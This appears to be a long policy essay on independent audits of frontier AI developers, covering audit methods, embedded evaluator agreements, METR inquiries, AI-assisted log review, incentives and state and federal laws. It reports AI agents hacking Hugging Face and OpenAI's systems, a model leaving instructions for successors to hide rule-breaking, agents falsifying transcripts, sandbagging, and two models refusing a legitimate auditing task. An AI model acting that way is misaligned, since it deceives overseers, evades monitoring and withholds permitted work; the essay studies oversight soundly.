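- how long Northmoor may take to comment on a draft
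- what the auditors may publish if Northmoor refuses access or ends the audit early

Next the auditors need access. According to The Decoder, METR wants independent investigators of an AI incident to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. For the most thorough investigations, it would also like to see how a model's behaviour changes when parts of the training data are missing.

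A routine audit may need less, but the auditors should get a full list of models and records before they choose what to examine. Northmoor could also give them a "hash" of its logs on the first day. This is a short code, computed from the files, that would change if anybody altered them. Months later, the auditors could use it to confirm that the logs hadn't changed, though not that they were accurate to begin with.

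The auditors then compare documents with direct evidence, and they have to do it in both directions. They look for computer logs of each safety test that Northmoor lists as completed, which accountants call vouching, to catch tests that never happened. They also look in Northmoor's list of models for each model that appears in the logs of training runs. Accountants call this tracing, and it is the only one of the two checks that catches a model Northmoor left off the list.

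Interviews help the auditors decide where to look. The auditors should choose whom to interview, talk to people without managers present and ask several people the same question. Suppose five of Northmoor's 100 engineers know about a skipped test. If the auditors interview 15 engineers at random, they have a 56% chance of reaching at least one of the five, but if Northmoor picks the 15, the chance may be zero. An engineer's account isn't proof, so the auditors should look for a record that confirms it.

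The auditors first repeat some of Northmoor's own tests to check whether its published results are reliable. They then run tests that Northmoor hasn't seen, on the version of the model that customers or employees use. Before testing, they should write down what would count as a failure, since it is easy to explain away an awkward result afterwards.

Northmoor then reads a draft and points out errors of fact, such as a misread log, and the auditors should correct them. They should not change "serious" to "notable" just because Northmoor prefers it. They should keep a list of every change Northmoor requested so that a supervisor can check where they gave way.

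The final report gives the finding on each claim, the evidence for it, and the questions the auditors couldn't answer. METR employees have contributed to two standards that could make such reports easier to compare. AEF-1 covers the independence, access and transparency of outside evaluations. STREAM covers what companies should disclose to show that their tests were rigorous. In November 2025, it dealt only with chemical and biological weapons.

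### Protecting secrets

AI companies worry that evaluators working on their premises could take proprietary information to rivals, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. Thieves may also attack the auditors. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys in March and used a substantial amount of its credits for public models. In May attackers probed its systems and tried but failed to reach internal data. METR believes nobody obtained sensitive information either time. But an auditor that stored the secrets of four developers would be a very attractive target.

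The simplest protection is to keep everything on the developer's premises. Between 21 July and 11 August 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, each sent one researcher to OpenAI to look for weaknesses in the system that monitors its AI agents. The researchers could read internal code and documents and speak to some technical staff. OpenAI had someone accompany them and gave them devices that they could not take off the premises.

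Working under escort at the developer's site slows auditors down and makes it harder for them to get help. They can't easily use their own software or show a puzzling file to a colleague back at their office, and an employee may hesitate to speak frankly with an escort present. The developer may also be able to see which files the auditors open, and so learn what they suspect.

A second possibility is for the audit firm to use separate teams. Companies planning a merger sometimes use a "clean team", a small group that studies both sides' confidential figures and passes on only agreed conclusions. An audit firm could similarly let one team see Northmoor's training methods and give only the findings to the team that works with Eastlake. The second team then has to take the first team's reasoning on trust. The firm also needs more people, and those who know most about Northmoor can't work with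 its competitors for some time, which is a serious drawback in a field with so few specialists.

A secure computing environment can keep each side's secrets from the other. Northmoor puts Tarn on a locked computer, the auditors send in their tests, and the computer releases only agreed results, such as the share of tests that Tarn passed. The auditors never hold the weights, and Northmoor never sees the test questions, so it can't train Tarn to answer them. This works well when the auditors know in advance what they want to measure, but if something surprising happens, they may be unable to read the transcript that would explain it. They also need proof that the locked computer holds the real Tarn.

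Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, thinks developers exaggerate the difficulty. According to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, she points out that safety assessors get access to nuclear and aircraft systems, whose makers also care about intellectual property. Her comparison shows that access is possible, but a reactor's control system is worth less to a competitor than a training method the competitor could copy within weeks.

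### OpenAI's embedded assessments

For years developers mostly invited outsiders to test a model shortly before its release. OpenAI has supported independent tests of early versions since GPT-4. Testing just before release comes too late to show how a model came to behave as it does, and it misses models that only employees use. The agreements that OpenAI announced on 16 November 2026 with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire also cover training and internal use.

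Apollo's agreement is the most fully documented. Six of its researchers will work inside OpenAI for four months, as Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reports from the two organisations' announcements. They will look for "subversion", meaning that a model covertly works against its developer's intentions, and they will assess four claims:

1. OpenAI's training did not give models an incentive for subversion.
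2. Strong evaluations and simulated attacks do not bring it out.
3. Models have not attempted it while people inside OpenAI were using them.
4. The reasoning behind it would be detectable.

UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* gives a real example that Apollo can start from: OpenAI has reported that, during training, GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving instructions for its future versions to hide errors and rule-breaking from users.

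All four claims are specific enough to check, but the evidence for the third depends heavily on the fourth. If a model could plan subversion without leaving any trace in its written reasoning, finding nothing in the internal records would be only weak evidence for the third claim. Apollo will publish one report on training and a second on the other three claims, including questions it could not assess.

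The agreement limits Apollo to particular models and periods. OpenAI may withhold information if sharing it would be technically infeasible, insecure or harmful to its intellectual property, but it has agreed not to do so merely because the information might make it look bad. Under the same restriction, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, including the evidence for a conclusion. Apollo may explain how the removals affect its conclusions and readers' ability to judge them.

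The terms for talking to staff are stricter. OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may talk to, though Apollo can suggest names. If another employee contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance. Apollo can't publish what it learns in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

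Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that someone switched a monitor off for a week. Apollo could look for a gap in the monitor's logs and report it. If OpenAI kept no such logs and declined to confirm the story, readers would learn only that something was missing. The terms reasonably protect OpenAI from rumour, but they give little protection to an engineer who fears for her job, because they involve her employer.

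METR is examining a run of reinforcement learning, a stage in which the model learns by earning rewards. Within that run, METR can test intermediate versions of the model, read training records and set its own priorities. It has also preliminarily agreed to assess OpenAI's monitoring again. ITPro reports that Goodfire will publish some of what it learns.

### The promise of employee-like access

On 12 September Amodei pledged that Anthropic would host embedded evaluators with the same access as an employee, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Critics say that OpenAI's agreements fall well short of that. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, counted only two organisations that seemed able to talk to employees at all, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). None of the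 four organisations involved can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

Tomek Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for the outsiders who investigated its agents' attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI has since fired him. He called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company now wanted to abandon quietly. Korbak knows better than most people what outside investigators need, though he may be bitter about being fired. Apollo also wants more access than it got. According to TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research*, Apollo argues that for an evaluation to be truly independent, evaluators need the same access as employees to all relevant data and records, even those the developer would like to hide.

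OpenAI answers that nobody has yet set standards for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It says assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, describes the access as deep and says it covers the tools and models that matter most for judging key safety claims. OpenAI also says the agreements support its commitments under the White House accord. Mowshowitz thinks the agreements may well satisfy the accord, and he welcomes them because nobody forced OpenAI to act, but he concludes that they do not meet Altman's earlier promise.

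Mowshowitz seems right on both points, though the missing access matters more for some claims than for others. To find out whether training rewarded subversion, Apollo needs training data and reward records much more than Slack messages. But if the claim were that managers never hurried a safety test because of a competitor's launch, Slack messages might be the best evidence. OpenAI's terms suit technical claims about models better than claims about how the company behaves under pressure, and rival developers most want to check the claims about behavior under pressure.

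TecnoAndroid reports that Anthropic made the pledge first, but that OpenAI seems to have been the first to act on it. METR's long inquiry at Anthropic in the autumn began a month before the pledge, so it does not count as acting on it. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat, McCandlish calls the inquiry and the pledge separate, though he cites the inquiry as a good illustration of why evaluators are useful.

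Anthropic had given other kinds of access before that. In October 2025 it gave METR both the redacted and unredacted drafts of a report on whether its models might sabotage the company's work, so METR could see what the public version would leave out, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). In March 2026 METR published the results of its attempts to defeat Anthropic's internal monitoring of AI agents (listed in METR's *Featured Research*).

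### METR's report on four developers

METR published its joint assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in May 2026. According to the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR's access to internal models included their raw "chains of thought", the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers. Each company also supplied non-public information about the model's abilities, how the company used and monitored AI internally, and the pace of progress.

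METR also used published documents, its own tests of these models and of public ones, and the results of an exercise in which embedded testers attacked a monitoring system. It then assessed whether AI agents would have the means, motive and opportunity to do harm inside a company. This analysis led to its warning about small rogue deployments.

METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company decided which non-public facts METR could disclose. The companies had no editorial control over the public report, according to Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*. A company could therefore keep an embarrassing fact private, but it couldn't make METR soften its description of the facts it disclosed. METR designed the exercise to repeat at intervals rather than at each new release, so a company can't avoid scrutiny by not releasing its best model.

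### METR's inquiry at Anthropic

METR's inquiry into how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Anthropic gave METR test scores for unreleased models, data on training methods and computing power, and forecasts for future models. It also allowed about 15 interviews with staff, which excluded some particularly sensitive topics.

METR's main measure was Anthropic's own index, which combines many test scores into one number. Since October 2025 the index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). So Anthropic had made about as much progress in one year as in the previous two, which supports METR's broader estimate of a twofold speed-up.

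The other evidence was harder to interpret. In informal polls, employees using the most capable internal model said that AI made them about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Infobae reports that METR considered these answers very weak evidence, because employees had given them with little thought and because speeding up individual employees doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. METR found no major obstacle likely to stop progress over the next 12 months, but it changed its mind about the possible obstacles several times and isn't confident in its conclusion.

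METR also lists reasons why its main figure could be wrong. The index favours tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate progress on messier work. Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later growth look faster by comparison. The figure could instead be too low if increased automation is already speeding up research further.

In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic had reported that its model Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings. The 26% figure looks different from METR's estimate, which is two months newer and measures a rate of improvement rather than a share of the work.

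The two numbers can't be converted into each other. If Claude finished that 26% of the work instantly and nothing else changed, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast (1/(1 − 0.26)). A twofold speed-up is still possible because, as METR's interviewees explained, most of the gain comes from AI helping with work that people lead.

Anthropic's estimates of speed are closer to METR's. Anthropic estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in its September system card for Claude Opus 5.5, and 1.7 times in its card for Haiku 5.5. METR explained that its own figure, 1.9, was higher than the Haiku 5.5 figure because it included newer, unreleased models. Part of the apparent further acceleration within weeks, from 1.5 to 1.7 to 1.9, therefore comes from that change in the data.

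Readers can check little of this for themselves. METR could publish its overall conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could disclose the removal and which conclusions it affected. METR accepts that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than would be ideal, according to *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German reprint of METR's text. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR's researchers also disagreed about how to interpret the evidence.

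McCandlish defends the cuts by arguing that an exact account of what drives the speed-up would help other companies go faster. This is a serious argument because the scheme is meant to calm a race, but any competitor could still learn from the public report that Anthropic was advancing about twice as fast as before.

### Six days inside OpenAI

METR's August inquiry at OpenAI was much shorter and began after OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face in July. OpenAI invited three people, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, to study how the agents had behaved. The three describe the arrangement in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

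OpenAI first offered them two days, starting on the evening of 29 July. After they raised questions about the data and pointed out gaps, it invited them back twice in August and gave them a larger set of transcripts. They spent a total of six days in OpenAI's offices, the only place they could read the agents' logs, and stayed until ten each night. Cotra told a reporter that they had learned some of the most important things about how the agents organised themselves only on the last day. They would have missed these if OpenAI had allowed only the original two days.

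The scope was also narrow, covering only 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts came from the final week. It left out earlier incidents during training, the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, and the company's plans for repair. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, thinks the later break-in probably matters more for judging how serious the incident was. OpenAI's own report covered the whole two months, but in less depth, and METR didn't check it.

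OpenAI could remove any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the inquiry. The investigators' private report included more than 100 direct extracts from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI limited the public version to 30, so the investigators paraphrased others. They state at the front of the public version that, apart from the cuts they describe, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions.

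They also changed the structure, emphasis and tone of some passages after comments from OpenAI. In a footnote, they admit they worried that their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders again, and that this worry affected some drafting and redaction decisions. They stand by their conclusions. The admission is unusually honest, and their worry is a concrete example of the "soft pressure" that Saurous described.

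### When an AI reads the records

The three investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them extremely long, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had posted. According to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026), they judged it "completely infeasible" to read everything themselves in the time they had, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models whose agents had taken part in the attack.

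They estimate that they used about $400,000 in credits, which OpenAI supplied free. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a complete AAL-1 audit costs about as much. OpenAI also limited how fast they could work, raising the limit from 40 million tokens (short pieces of text) per minute to 180 million and then to 400 million. An auditor who depends on the developer for the reading machine, the credits and the speed limit will find it hard to continue if relations go bad.

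Wijk called the AI "very credulous" because the agents' own explanations often persuaded it. The agents' invented vocabulary also confused it. The investigators didn't notice GPT-5.6 Sol lying to them, but they weren't confident that they would have. The records were not fully reliable either, since agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts that the team evaluated, all on a small scale.

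Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, asked several models to find misbehaviour in METR transcripts that people had already labelled. With a false alarm rate of 5% on innocent transcripts, the best models caught nearly all the cases of cheating on tests and around 80% of the cases of "sandbagging", in which a model hides its abilities. Two recent Anthropic models refused to do the task.

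Whether 80% is good enough depends on the question. Suppose an auditor gives 100,000 transcripts to an AI with these error rates for sandbagging:

| | 0.1% of transcripts are bad | 5% of transcripts are bad |
|---|---|---|
| Bad transcripts | 100 | 5,000 |
| Caught | 80 | 4,000 |
| Missed | 20 | 1,000 |
| False alarms | 4,995 | 4,750 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 1.6% | 46% |

If the claim is that no model ever hid its abilities, 20 missed cases are fatal, and people would have to read about 5,000 alarms to find the other 80. If the auditor wants to know roughly how often it happens, the errors can be corrected. Let a be the share of transcripts that raise an alarm. The share that are really bad is then about

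(a − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05).

In the last column, a is 8.75%, and the formula correctly gives 5%. Hall and Thompson reach the same practical conclusion, that AI auditors are very useful for estimating how common bad behaviour is but unsuitable where it is vital to catch nearly every case.

The correction works only if the AI makes mistakes as often on the new transcripts as it did on the labelled ones. An auditor can test this by hiding known bad transcripts among the real ones. If the AI finds 40 of 50, its true detection rate is probably between about 67% and 89%, at least for cases like those. People should also read a random sample of the transcripts it passed as innocent, and use a second model from another company. Code can check that every quotation in the AI's summary appears in the original log. None of this would reliably expose a model capable of judging the planted cases correctly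 while deliberately misreporting the others, so people should read at least some of the evidence behind any important finding.

### Signs of a weak report

Few readers will ever see the evidence behind an audit, but they can look for certain faults in the report:

- The conclusion is broader than the scope. METR's August inquiry concentrated on one week, so anyone who cites it to show that OpenAI has repaired its systems is claiming more than the investigators did.
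- The auditors don't state how long they had, which versions they examined or what the developer refused to show them.
- The auditors can't say whether redactions mattered. After the summer review of its monitoring, OpenAI received a 61-page report and the public got a broad summary. METR and Redwood had agreed not to disclose what OpenAI removed, and they expect better terms in future.
- Nobody has checked the repairs. OpenAI told the same reviewers that it had fixed every weakness affecting the safeguards it was using, but they had not verified this when they published.
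- Soft evidence carries a hard conclusion. In May 2026 METR (2026) found that an Anthropic report on the risks of automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other faults, the report drew on a staff survey that, because of its small sample and the way Anthropic had framed the questions, said little about the overall risk.
- An AI read most of the records, and the auditors give no estimate of how often it was wrong.

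Heavy redaction is a weakness too, but readers can allow for it if the auditors are open about what they saw. For its assessment of the same Anthropic report, METR received a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR says in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that it tries to mark each place where private evidence influenced its conclusions. If an auditor doesn't do this, readers can't tell which conclusions they have to take on trust.

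## Getting developers to take part

An auditing scheme can lose much of its benefit if one important developer stays out. Eastlake has little reason to slow down if the competitor it fears most has never agreed to an audit. There are four main ways to get developers to join, and each tends to miss different companies.

| Route | Why a developer would join | Who tends to stay out |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pledge | To improve its reputation or head off a law | Companies that few people are watching, or that would fail a strict check |
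| Market pressure | Buyers or insurers ask for a certificate | Developers with few business customers, or with a product that buyers can't do without |
| Relief from liability | An audit helps it in court | Developers that don't expect lawsuits, or couldn't pay the damages anyway |
| Legal duty | To avoid fines or keep the right to sell | Companies below the law's thresholds or beyond its reach |

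### Why a weak seal attracts the wrong firms

In the 2000s, websites could pay a company called TRUSTe for a seal showing that their privacy practices met its standards. In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (2009), the economist Benjamin Edelman looked up about half a million popular websites in the records of SiteAdvisor, a service that automatically downloaded sites' programs and gave sites email addresses to see whether spam followed. By SiteAdvisor's measure, 5.4% of the sites with TRUSTe's seal were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of the sites without it.

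The gap remained when Edelman compared only complex commercial sites, which have more opportunities to misbehave. Sites with the competing BBBOnLine seal, which had somewhat stricter rules, were slightly more trustworthy than average. Edelman's comparison is a little unfair to TRUSTe, because a site could honour its privacy policy and still offer unpleasant software. But TRUSTe wasn't checking privacy very carefully either. In 2014 it settled Federal Trade Commission charges that it had skipped more than 1,000 of the yearly reviews it had promised.

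The worst firms may want a weak certification seal most because they gain most from looking trustworthy. Suppose a seal for AI developers costs $1 million in fees and staff time. Eastlake, a developer whose customers already trust it, would earn only $500,000 more with the seal, so it doesn't apply. A careless competitor that is losing customers would earn $3 million more. If the test is easy, only the careless company applies, and buyers should treat the seal as a warning. If the careless company also had to make $5 million of repairs to pass, it would stay away, and the seal might become valuable enough for Eastlake to want it.

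The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme shows a similar pattern. After a gas leak in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, American manufacturers feared new laws, and their trade association committed every member to codes on matters such as pollution and accident prevention. Andrew King and Michael Lenox studied the results in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), using the government's register of toxic releases from 1987 to 1996 for about 3,600 plants owned by some 1,500 companies. They weighted each chemical by toxicity and compared each plant's releases with those of similar-sized plants in the same industry.

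The companies that joined polluted more than others in their industries, and then improved more slowly than those that stayed out. At the time, the association had no outside auditors and had not expelled anyone for breaking the codes. Since companies chose whether to join, King and Lenox could not prove that membership slowed improvement. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger tried to separate the programme's effect from differences between the companies that joined and those that didn't. In *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013), they estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted air pollution by about 16%.

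The same two economists estimated, however, that the programme had reduced accidents by more than two-thirds. One possible reason is that an explosion destroys the company's own plant and makes the news, while slightly higher pollution does neither. If AI developers behave similarly, a voluntary scheme may do more to prevent spectacular failures than to stop a company quietly shortening its tests, even though stopping the latter matters more in a race.

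### From the 2023 pledges to the White House Accord

In 2023 leading AI developers made voluntary commitments to the Biden White House, including to test their models with outside help and protect model weights. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed. The average company earned just over half the available points overall, but only 17% of the points for protecting model weights. Some companies may have done more than they disclosed, but their rivals had no way to know.

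The White House Accord of September 2026 asks for more. According to the National Law Review, each company should have internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives both sets of reports. But the Accord doesn't define independence, set qualifications for auditors or require anyone to publish a report, and it doesn't penalise companies that do nothing. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that Donald Trump has encouraged the industry to police itself.

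The Accord has one advantage over Responsible Care, which is that it has only six corporate signatories, and journalists, employees and competitors watch them all closely. A signatory that never appointed an auditor would probably attract attention, but one that appointed a lenient auditor might not, because nobody outside would see the report. Amazon and Microsoft, which also build large models, have not signed.

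### What buyers and insurers can demand

Large buyers can give developers a reason to get certified by making certification a condition of their contracts. The US Defense Department used to let contractors declare for themselves that they protected sensitive information, but in 2019 its inspector general found that many were not following the rules consistently. The department has since begun requiring certification to win contracts, with outside assessors examining many of the contractors who handle such information.

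Few buyers of AI have that much power. A hospital that needs one of the three or four best models can't easily insist on an audit that none of their makers wants. It also has little reason to pay for the evidence Eastlake wants about Northmoor's unreleased models. But buyers can help enforce a legal duty. Fisher Phillips' *Strict AI Safety Rules Coming to Illinois*, a law firm's guide to the state's new law, warns businesses to check that their AI suppliers comply.

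An insurer has a stronger reason to examine an AI system closely, because it pays when something goes wrong. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up, published a standard called AIUC-1 in 2025 that links certification to insurance. The standard covers AI agents that businesses use, with requirements on privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and harm to society. A certificate lasts a year, and the holder has to repeat technical tests every quarter. In early 2026 ElevenLabs, which sells AI voices, announced insurance for its voice agents based on an AIUC-1 certificate.

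Insurance of this kind covers ordinary business losses, such as those from an agent leaking a customer's data or making a false promise that the company has to honour. It has little to do with how fast a developer trains its next model. Munich Re and Armilla also sell cover for AI systems that perform worse than promised, while other insurers are cutting back their AI cover. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policies for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that let insurers exclude harm caused by generative AI from general liability cover. W. R. Berkley, a large insurer, has drafted a much broader exclusion for some of its policies.

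The largest developers have trouble buying enough insurance. The *Financial Times* reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks, far less than it might need, and that both OpenAI and Anthropic had considered using investors' money to settle claims. Insurers can afford to cover thousands of separate accidents because most customers have none in a given year, but a fault in one model could cause losses for thousands of customers on the same day, which insurers can't easily afford.

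The mutual insurer of American nuclear plants influences safety, but it covers damage to the plants themselves, and a federal law limits what the industry owes the public after an accident. AI developers could set up a similar mutual insurer. Until they do, insurance is more likely to improve the AI agents that businesses buy than to restrain frontier developers.

### Offering relief from liability

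A government can also encourage audits by giving developers some protection in lawsuits. Since 2018 Ohio has given companies that follow a recognised cybersecurity standard a defence against some lawsuits over data breaches. Under the federal SAFETY Act of 2002, the seller of an anti-terrorism product can submit it to the Department of Homeland Security for review. If the department approves the product, the seller's liability after an attack cannot exceed the amount of insurance the department requires. California's recent law on AI auditors offers much less protection, since a court may consider an audit but doesn't have to give it much weight.

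Relief from liability is worth most to a developer that expects lawsuits and has enough money to lose. It is worth less in a catastrophe, where the harm can exceed the developer's total worth. Suppose Northmoor is worth $20 billion and its next model has a 1% chance of causing $500 billion of harm. The expected harm is $5 billion, but Northmoor can lose only $20 billion, so its own expected loss is at most $200 million. A $150 million precaution that halved the chance of harm would save society an expected $2.5 billion but save Northmoor at most $100 million. Northmoor would refuse it, and relief from liability would give it even less reason to be careful.

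The right amount of legal protection for audited developers is hard to set. If an audit helps only slightly in court, few developers will seek one for that reason, but if it protects them completely, they have less reason to be careful afterwards. A legislature could link the protection to what the auditor found, so that a developer loses it after ignoring a warning in the report or withholding evidence. Developers would still choose whether to take part, and one with no customers, and so few people likely to sue it, could reasonably decide not to.

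### A legal duty that few employers seemed to follow

New York City has tried to make AI audits compulsory. Under Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, an employer that uses certain software to screen people for jobs or promotions must have had an independent auditor test it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates that it uses the software. The auditor compares how often the software selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups. If it selects 50% of men and 35% of women, the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.7. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a very low one and keep using the software.

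Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers for the audit reports and notices to candidates that the law requires. The students found 18 reports and 13 notices. The law covers only software that largely decides the outcome, and employers judge for themselves whether theirs does. An employer that publishes nothing may have no such software, may have decided that its software isn't covered because a manager has the final say, or may be ignoring the law, and outsiders can't tell which.

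The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection mostly waited for complaints, and received two in two years. It also checked 32 companies and found one problem. In a review published in December 2025, the New York State Comptroller's auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations. When the auditors called the city's helpline to complain about hiring software, three-quarters of their calls went to the wrong place.

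Employers may also have had a reason to hide bad results, since publishing them is riskier than publishing nothing if nobody checks. A published ratio of 0.7 could help a rejected candidate sue for discrimination, while the fine for publishing nothing is at most $500 at first and at most $1,500 a day for later violations.

A frontier AI scheme should be easier to enforce, since listing a dozen developers is much easier than listing every employer in New York. But the law should base coverage on facts a regulator can check, such as spending or computing power, rather than on a company's interpretation of its own role. The regulator also has to look for violations itself, because the public is even less likely to notice a missing safety test than a missing notice on a careers page.

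### The rules for frontier developers

Illinois is so far the only American state that requires outside audits of frontier developers. Advocates wanted the same requirement in California and New York, but neither final law kept it, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. The Illinois figures below come from Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), and those for the federal bill from the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

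| Rule | Who is covered | What outsiders examine | From when | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year | Compliance, once a year | Law from 1 January 2027, audits from 1 January 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| New York RAISE Act | Mainly frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue | No compulsory audit; developers publish safety plans and report incidents | 1 January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million |
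| California SB 53 | Mainly frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue | No compulsory audit; developers publish safety plans and report incidents | 1 January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models on the EU market, presumed to include any trained with more than 10²⁵ operations | Under the Code, outside evaluators test the model, with exceptions | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
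| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | Large developers: over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years. Very large ones: over $5 billion and at least $10 billion | Large: compliance, once a year. Very large: also whether safeguards are adequate, at least every six months | About a year after enactment; adequacy checks about a year after the first suitable auditor is licensed | $1 million per violation per day |
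| White House Accord | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI | Whether internal controls work | Signed 29 September 2026 | None |

The three state laws are otherwise very similar. All of them require large developers to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk (DLA Piper, 2026). California's law, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, defines a catastrophic risk as one of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify*, by Scott Singer and others, describes California's approach as trusting companies to design their own precautions while giving government the power to verify their claims. Illinois adds a private auditor, who will mostly check whether the company followed its own plan.

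The EU's Code asks developers that sign its safety chapter for outside tests of their models. A developer can skip these tests if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if it searched early for qualified evaluators and found none. The Code suggests a public call lasting 20 working days as one way to search. If the search fails, the developer only has to allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk. Because there are so few qualified evaluators, this exception could apply quite often. Meta refused to sign the Code when it came out in 2025, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. Companies that don't sign have to show in some other way that they comply with the AI Act.

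Revenue thresholds can also miss developers that spend heavily but sell little. Ilya Sutskever, a former chief scientist of OpenAI, co-founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024 to build a superintelligent system without selling other products first. Such a laboratory might never reach $500 million in revenue before it finished its most dangerous model, so the Illinois audit would not apply. It would also fall below both of the higher tiers in the federal bill, however much it spent, because each requires a developer to exceed both a revenue and a spending figure. Spending or computing power alone would be a better test for a scheme meant to slow a race.

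The penalties vary widely. For a developer with $50 billion in yearly revenue, the largest Illinois fine for a single violation is about half an hour's sales, while a fine of 3% of turnover would be $1.5 billion. The federal bill counts each day as a new violation, so a year-long violation could cost $365 million, about 22% of average yearly revenue for the smallest company in the top tier. Fines as small as Illinois's can't offset a large reward for rushing, though a public finding that a company broke its word might hurt it more than the fine would.

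### What the FRONTIER Act would change

Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in the House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. Its most important addition is to have outsiders judge whether a very large developer's precautions are good enough, as well as whether the developer followed them. Only organisations licensed by a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could do this work. They would send each report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not withhold an unfavourable one. The Under Secretary would have to revoke an organisation's licence if models it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the organisation had warned of the problem and the developer had ignored its advice.

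The bill defines adequate precautions as those that make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This test is questionable in a race, because the bill doesn't say which benefits count. Suppose Northmoor expects its next model to bring $1 trillion in benefits, mostly from new medicines, and accepts a 1% chance of a disaster costing $50 trillion. The expected loss is $500 billion, so the model passes. But if Eastlake would release an equally useful model three months later, most of those medicines would arrive anyway, and releasing first adds only three months of benefit. If those three months are worth $50 billion, the expected loss is ten times the benefit and the release fails.

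According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the Secretary of Commerce could also suspend work on a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and developers who disobeyed could be fined up to $10 million per violation per day. In return, the original bill would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in the areas it covers, and the summary lists the Illinois law as one of the bill's targets. If Congress passed the bill unchanged, a federal audit would replace the Illinois one.

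That bargain is now in doubt. On 19 November Trahan outlined a revision that would preserve stricter state laws, but she had not released the full text ten days later (Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026)). *Politico* reported that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and that Trahan might go ahead without him, according to a summary in Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). Her version would also require audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement.

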